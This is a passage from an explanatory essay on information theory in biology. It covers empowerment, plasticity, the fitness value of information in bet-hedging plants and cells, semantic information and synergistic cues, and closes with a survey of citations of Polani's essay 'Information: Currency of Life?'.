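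The empowerment agent may have stayed put because it looked only five steps ahead, while the food sources are eight steps apart. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did not try ten steps because that would have meant evaluating about 9.8 million action sequences for each state instead of 3,125. The agent still found food, even though nothing in its objective labels food as good. This was probably because being near food let it choose between different future energy levels, which its sensors could tell apart. Avoiding starvation is a less likely reason, since a well-fed agent can't starve within five steps.

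Finally, empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. Seeking high empowerment leads the robot to the top, where it could descend in any direction, but gives it no reason to descend. Ji and colleagues use a separate measure, effective empowerment, for the influence an agent actually exerts. An animal needs to exert some influence because food within reach doesn't benefit it unless it eats.

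### A large capacity and few bits taken in

Parsimony, which favours less information, is compatible with empowerment, which favours more, because they apply to different arrows in the perception-action loop. The agent that reached the corner of Polani's grid by random steps took in no information, yet in most cells it could have gone in any of four directions. Csaky proves more generally that an agent can have any number of bits of empowerment while learning nothing about the hidden state of its world.

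Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, did find a conflict, though between slightly different quantities. They define an agent's plasticity as the amount of information that flows from its observations into its later actions. Since the environment "acts" on the agent by producing observations, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. They prove that the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same period cannot exceed a limit that depends on the number of possible actions and observations and the length of the period.

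One example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the light goes on and off at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse receives the most new information from its environment but has no influence over the light. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. The rooms between give it intermediate degrees of control. An on-off light can carry at most one bit per step, so the more the mouse controls the light, the less it can learn from it.

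Here, though, empowerment means the influence that a particular agent exerts during that period, as in the effective empowerment of Ji and colleagues. Under the limit, an animal can still have a large unused capacity to act while it takes in information, and Abel and colleagues note that an agent can alternate between learning and control. If anything, parsimony helps, because an agent that lets fewer observations affect its actions leaves more room for influence.

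A more practical conflict is over energy. Muscles and sense organs are expensive to maintain, and *Keep Your Options Open* includes the conjecture that organisms will tend to lose actions whose effects they can't sense and senses that their actions can't affect. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose a measure that takes the expense into account. Mainly with AI systems and robots in mind, they divide the information an agent can send through its actions by the average energy those actions take, and look for the way of acting that makes this ratio as large as possible:

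$$\eta=\sup_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)}\frac{I(A_1,\dots,A_n;S')}{\mathbb{E}[\text{energy used}]}$$

On the dry open grid, suppose staying put for one step takes 1 unit of energy and moving takes 2. If the agent chooses all five actions equally often, it gets the full 2.32 bits at an average of 1.8 units, or 1.29 bits per unit. It gets the highest ratio, 1.36 bits per unit, by staying put 39% of the time, though this lowers the information to 2.18 bits.

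The ratio depends heavily on which energy is counted. If staying still took no energy, the agent could make the ratio arbitrarily large by moving ever more rarely, because even the choice to stay still carries some information. To avoid this, Takahashi and Hayashi recommend counting all the energy an agent uses over the period, including while idle. Their one worked example concerns how efficiently language models learn, and they report no value of empowerment per joule for any robot or organism.

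## What a bit is worth to survival, and how the essay has been cited

If information is a currency in any strong sense, one should be able to say how much a bit adds to survival. The abstract of Polani's essay gives no such rate, but the biologists Bergstrom and Lachmann had worked one out four years earlier in *The fitness value of information* (2005). John Kelly had shown in 1956 that in simple betting games, a gambler's information about the outcome limits how fast the winnings can grow. Bergstrom and Lachmann applied the same mathematics to offspring instead of money.

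### What a cue adds to growth

A hypothetical annual plant grows where each year is equally likely to be wet or dry. Each seed grows into a form suited to either wet or dry years, and only the plants suited to that year survive. Each survivor leaves $w$ seeds.

If all the seeds grew into the wet-year form, the first dry year would end the lineage. Without a forecast, the lineage that does best in the long run grows half its seeds into each form. Half of them survive each year, so the population multiplies by $w/2$. With a cue that forecasts the year perfectly, every seed could grow into the right form, and the population would multiply by $w$. The cue carries 1 bit and doubles the growth rate per generation, which adds exactly 1 to its base-2 logarithm.

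Now suppose the cue is right 90% of the time, like the smell at the fork. The lineage's best response is to grow 90% of its seeds into the form that the cue favours and 10% into the other. It multiplies by $0.9w$ when the cue is right and by $0.1w$ when it is wrong. Growth compounds from year to year, so the long-run rate is a geometric average:

$$w\times 0.9^{0.9}\times 0.1^{0.1}\approx 0.72\,w$$

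This is about 1.45 times the growth of the lineage with no cue. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is 0.531, exactly the number of bits the cue carries. After ten generations, the lineage with the cue would be about 40 times as large as the one without it. If every seed followed the cue, the lineage would grow even more in an average year, but the first wrong forecast would wipe it out.

The number of seeds, $w$, cancels out of the comparison, so a plant that leaves 4 seeds gains the same factor from a given cue as one that leaves 4,000.

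The fitness value of information is this increase in a population's long-term growth rate from using a cue. Bergstrom and Lachmann also describe it as the largest loss of fitness that natural selection would favour in exchange for the information. In the example, the lineage could lose up to 31% of its seeds to the upkeep of its sensors and still keep pace with a lineage without sensors. With a perfect cue, it could lose up to half.

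### When a bit buys less, and when it buys more

Bergstrom and Lachmann prove that, under their assumptions, the gain cannot exceed the mutual information between the cue and the environment, whatever the payoffs. For example, a cue with two equally likely values can at most double the factor by which a lineage multiplies each year. Suppose one lineage responds to the cue, while the members of another pick one of the two responses at random. Each year, half of the second lineage picks the response that the first is using, so the second lineage multiplies by at least half as much.

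A bit can easily be worth less than that. Suppose the plants that don't match the year survive half as well as the others instead of dying. Bergstrom and Lachmann's formulas then give the gains in the fourth column below. The last column is for the case where each seed has its own sensor, which their bound doesn't cover.

| Cue is right | Bits it carries | Gain if mismatch is fatal | Gain if mismatch halves survival | Gain if mismatch is fatal and each seed senses separately |
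|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.263 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.315 | 0.848 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.415 | 1 |

When a mismatch only halves survival, the weak cue is still worth its full number of bits, because the lineage keeps hedging after receiving it. With the 90% cue, the lineage does best to stop hedging and follow the cue. Once it does, the cue's value depends on how much a mismatch reduces survival as well as on the number of bits.

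A cue can also carry information and be worth nothing. If nine years in ten are wet and growing the wrong form for the year only halves survival, the lineage should grow only the wet-year form. A cue that is right 60% of the time would carry about 0.011 bits here, but a wet year would still be much more likely even after a dry forecast, so the plant should grow the wet-year form whatever the cue.

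The bound assumes that all members of the population face the same environment and receive the same cue. The first assumption holds fairly well for drought but not for predation, since a predator may take one member of a herd and leave the next. The second is harder to defend, because organisms mostly sense the world with their own organs and make their own mistakes. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, found that when individuals process information separately, its value can exceed the mutual information.

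Kobayashi and Sughiyama proved a general version of this in *Individual Sensing can Gain more Fitness than its Information* (2017). On average, a population whose members sense separately grows at least as fast as one whose members share a cue of the same accuracy. In the plant example, if each seed has its own sensor and the errors are independent, 90% of the seeds are right every year. The population then multiplies by $0.9w$, a gain of 0.848 bits, although each seed gets only 0.531 bits from its sensor.

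This is consistent with information theory, because the population as a whole holds many independent readings that together would identify the year almost with certainty. No seed has access to the others' readings, but seeds that misread the year die and those that read it correctly multiply. Kobayashi and Sughiyama attribute the extra growth to this selection of organisms that sensed correctly by chance. Hedging also becomes a mistake, since growth would fall to $0.82w$ if each seed followed its own sensor only 90% of the time.

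They also simulated cells that switch between two nutrients, with sensors that were right 80% of the time whichever nutrient was plentiful. In some runs the population with the shared signal grew faster because the signal happened to be right, but on average the population with separate sensing grew faster. In the published version, *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (2019), they acknowledge that the model doesn't limit how many cells the environment can support or let cells alter their surroundings. Both are large omissions for bacteria, which often run out of food and pollute their surroundings with waste.

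The value of a bit also depends on how much an organism already knows. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) models self-replicating individuals in a changing environment. In this model, the marginal value of information is infinite for a system that has none and falls as the system gains information, though never to zero. The pattern is much the same for the seeds with separate sensors, where the first 0.029 bits add 0.263 to the logarithm of growth and the last 0.469 bits add only 0.152.

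A bit can have negative value if collecting it reduces an animal's expected reproduction. Field and Bonsall (2018), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, model this by subtracting a fixed amount from expected reproduction whenever an animal collects information. If the information can't improve its choice of action, perhaps because only one action would let it survive or because there are no predators around to detect, the animal is worse off for collecting it. They suggest this could help explain why sleeping animals respond so little to their surroundings. The argument gives information parsimony some support in principle, but Field and Bonsall don't measure how often real animals are in this position.

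### How many bits a level of fitness requires

In *Information and fitness*, Taylor, Tishby and Bialek (2007) consider a cell whose internal state, such as the amount of an enzyme it makes, affects how fast it grows in each environment. They show that for the cell to reach a given average growth rate across many environments, its internal state must carry a minimum number of bits about them. This is the same calculation as the one for relevant information, with growth rate as the measure of success.

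Taylor and colleagues use the example of the *lac* genes, with which the bacterium *E. coli* digests the sugar lactose. The proteins made from these genes help when there is lactose, but making them slows growth, so the best amount depends on the lactose concentration. Taylor and colleagues took the growth rates from an earlier experiment and assumed a spread of concentrations. A cell with perfect information about the concentration could grow about 1.6% faster. A cell with almost no information could still gain about 1% by varying the amount of protein it makes, regardless of the lactose. Most of the remaining gain requires less than one bit of information, but the last 0.1% requires well over one.

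A cell that could only switch the genes on or off would therefore grow slightly more slowly than one with finer control, and could lose to it over thousands of generations. Taylor and colleagues estimate that if the nutrient were scarce, a second bit would increase growth by about 1%, enough for selection to act much faster.

They find that near maximum growth, halving the remaining shortfall takes another half a bit for each gene the cell has to control. *From bit to it* (2007) reports a similar pattern in a model of a metabolic network growing on glucose, where each further bit about the glucose concentration halves the shortfall. If gathering information takes any resources, a cell with such diminishing returns should stop short of perfect information.

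Measurements of gene regulation suggest that a gene's expression level can carry less than three bits, and usually less than two. Taylor and colleagues conjecture that cells need nearly all of this capacity to grow reasonably well, but they say the data are too limited for a firm conclusion. They propose measuring growth and gene expression in the same single cells, which would show how close a real organism comes to using the minimum information needed for its growth.

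### Which bits count

*Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation*, by Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby, had described two obstacles to any informational theory of life: some bits are surely more valuable to organisms than others, and it is hard to imagine evolution selecting for an abstract quantity such as a number of bits.

Taylor and colleagues answer the second objection by pointing out that selection for faster growth keeps raising the minimum number of bits needed, so "evolution does select for an abstract, information theoretic property". This is true of the minimum, but having enough bits does not guarantee faster growth. Two bacteria could each hold two bits about their surroundings, but if one bacterium's bits were irrelevant to its growth, selection would treat them very differently.

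The objection about value is harder to answer. Bialek and his co-authors make some progress by pointing out that an organism can sense only what has already happened, while its actions take effect later. It uses resources to collect bits about the past but benefits only from bits about the future. As it watches for longer, the part of its data that helps with prediction grows more slowly than the total. They conjecture that organisms which get the most fitness from their resources also keep the most predictive information for a given amount of information about the past. This would rule out many useless bits, but not all, since an organism could predict things that make no difference to it.

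Another approach defines the valuable bits by their effect on survival. *The Physics of Life*, by Stuart Bartlett and colleagues, describes a definition that Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed in 2018. They take the mutual information between an organism and its environment, scramble part of it, and check whether the organism becomes less able to stay alive. If it does, that part is called semantic information. An animal at the fork that knows both where the food is and whether the ground is wet has 2 bits. Only 1 of them is semantic information, because scrambling the animal's knowledge of the ground would do it no harm.

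Bartlett and colleagues report a test of this on a simulated forager. Researchers added noise to its food sensor and measured its expected lifetime. The noise made no difference up to a threshold, beyond which expected lifetime fell steadily. The forager got the most viability per bit at the threshold. With a perfect sensor, it therefore had surplus information in the sense that parsimony requires.

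This definition accounts for value, but it loses some of the generality that made Shannon's measure attractive. Researchers can count the bits in a smell without knowing what the smell is for, but to use the scrambling test they need a good model of what keeps the particular organism alive. The examples so far are simulations, and Bartlett and colleagues suggest that experimenters might try the test in synthetic cells and continuous-flow reactors.

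The value of a bit can also change from one moment to the next. In *Subjective Information and Survival in a Simulated Biological System*, Barker, Pierobon and Thomas (2022) study an organism that needs more than one nutrient. The value of sensing each nutrient depends on the organism's current state. Thomas was one of the three critics who suggested such an organism at the end of the ring-world paper.

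### Why bits do not add up like money

As with the matching cues at the fork, two cues can be worthless apart and valuable together. Suppose the year is wet exactly when one of two chemicals in the soil is present without the other, a relation called exclusive-or, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two chemicals and $E$ is the kind of year, then

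$$I(X;E)=0,\qquad I(Y;E)=0,\qquad I(X,Y;E)=1\text{ bit}$$

A plant doubles its growth if it can detect both chemicals but gains nothing from detecting only one. Selection for better forecasts therefore couldn't favour either sensor until the plant had the other. But when cues overlap, as the two sniffs at the fork did, the second adds less than the first.

Polani, who denies in his 2020 keynote abstract that information is additive, still thinks one can treat it as a resource "to a significant extent". Bergstrom and Lachmann seem to disagree, since they write that the logarithm makes information additive, so that one can add up what successive cues provide. Both statements are true. The total is always what the first cue provides plus what the second adds for an organism that already has the first:

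$$I(X,Y;E)=I(X;E)+I(Y;E\mid X)$$

We can measure information in bits, but the value of a sense organ depends on which others the organism has.

### Who has cited the essay

The University of Hertfordshire's research portal listed 64 citations of *Information: Currency of Life?* in the Scopus index as of 14 March 2026, or about four a year. A citation counts whether it builds on the essay, disputes it or mentions it in passing.

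Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas are the essay's most direct critics. Polani's 2011 paper on embodiment cites the essay for the parsimony principle, then develops the principle with the grid-world calculations.

Adami cites the essay in the first sentence of his conclusion, "Information is the central currency for organismal fitness". He asserts what Polani posed as a question, but he doesn't discuss the essay's arguments, and his evidence comes from elsewhere. In one experiment he reviews, simulated agents evolved for 50,000 generations to get through a maze that required memory. Across 64 runs, integrated information was the measure that best tracked fitness, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Integrated information is roughly how much a network processes as a whole beyond what its parts process separately. The information that passes from an agent's actions to its next sensor readings tracked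 fitness less well.

Adami suspects that some fundamental law links information to fitness, but he concludes that no general expression directly relates the measures he considers to fitness. He adds that it is meaningless to compare how much information organisms in different niches have, because their information is about different things. This restriction is awkward for something he calls a currency, since people use a currency mainly to compare unlike goods.

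Research on the fitness value of information has developed largely without the essay. The papers by Bergstrom and Lachmann and by Taylor and colleagues came before it, and Kobayashi and Sughiyama do not cite it among the roughly 40 references in their 2017 version. In *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett and colleagues credit Polani for work on "meaningful" information, but they cite a 2002 paper he wrote with Nehaniv and others for this.
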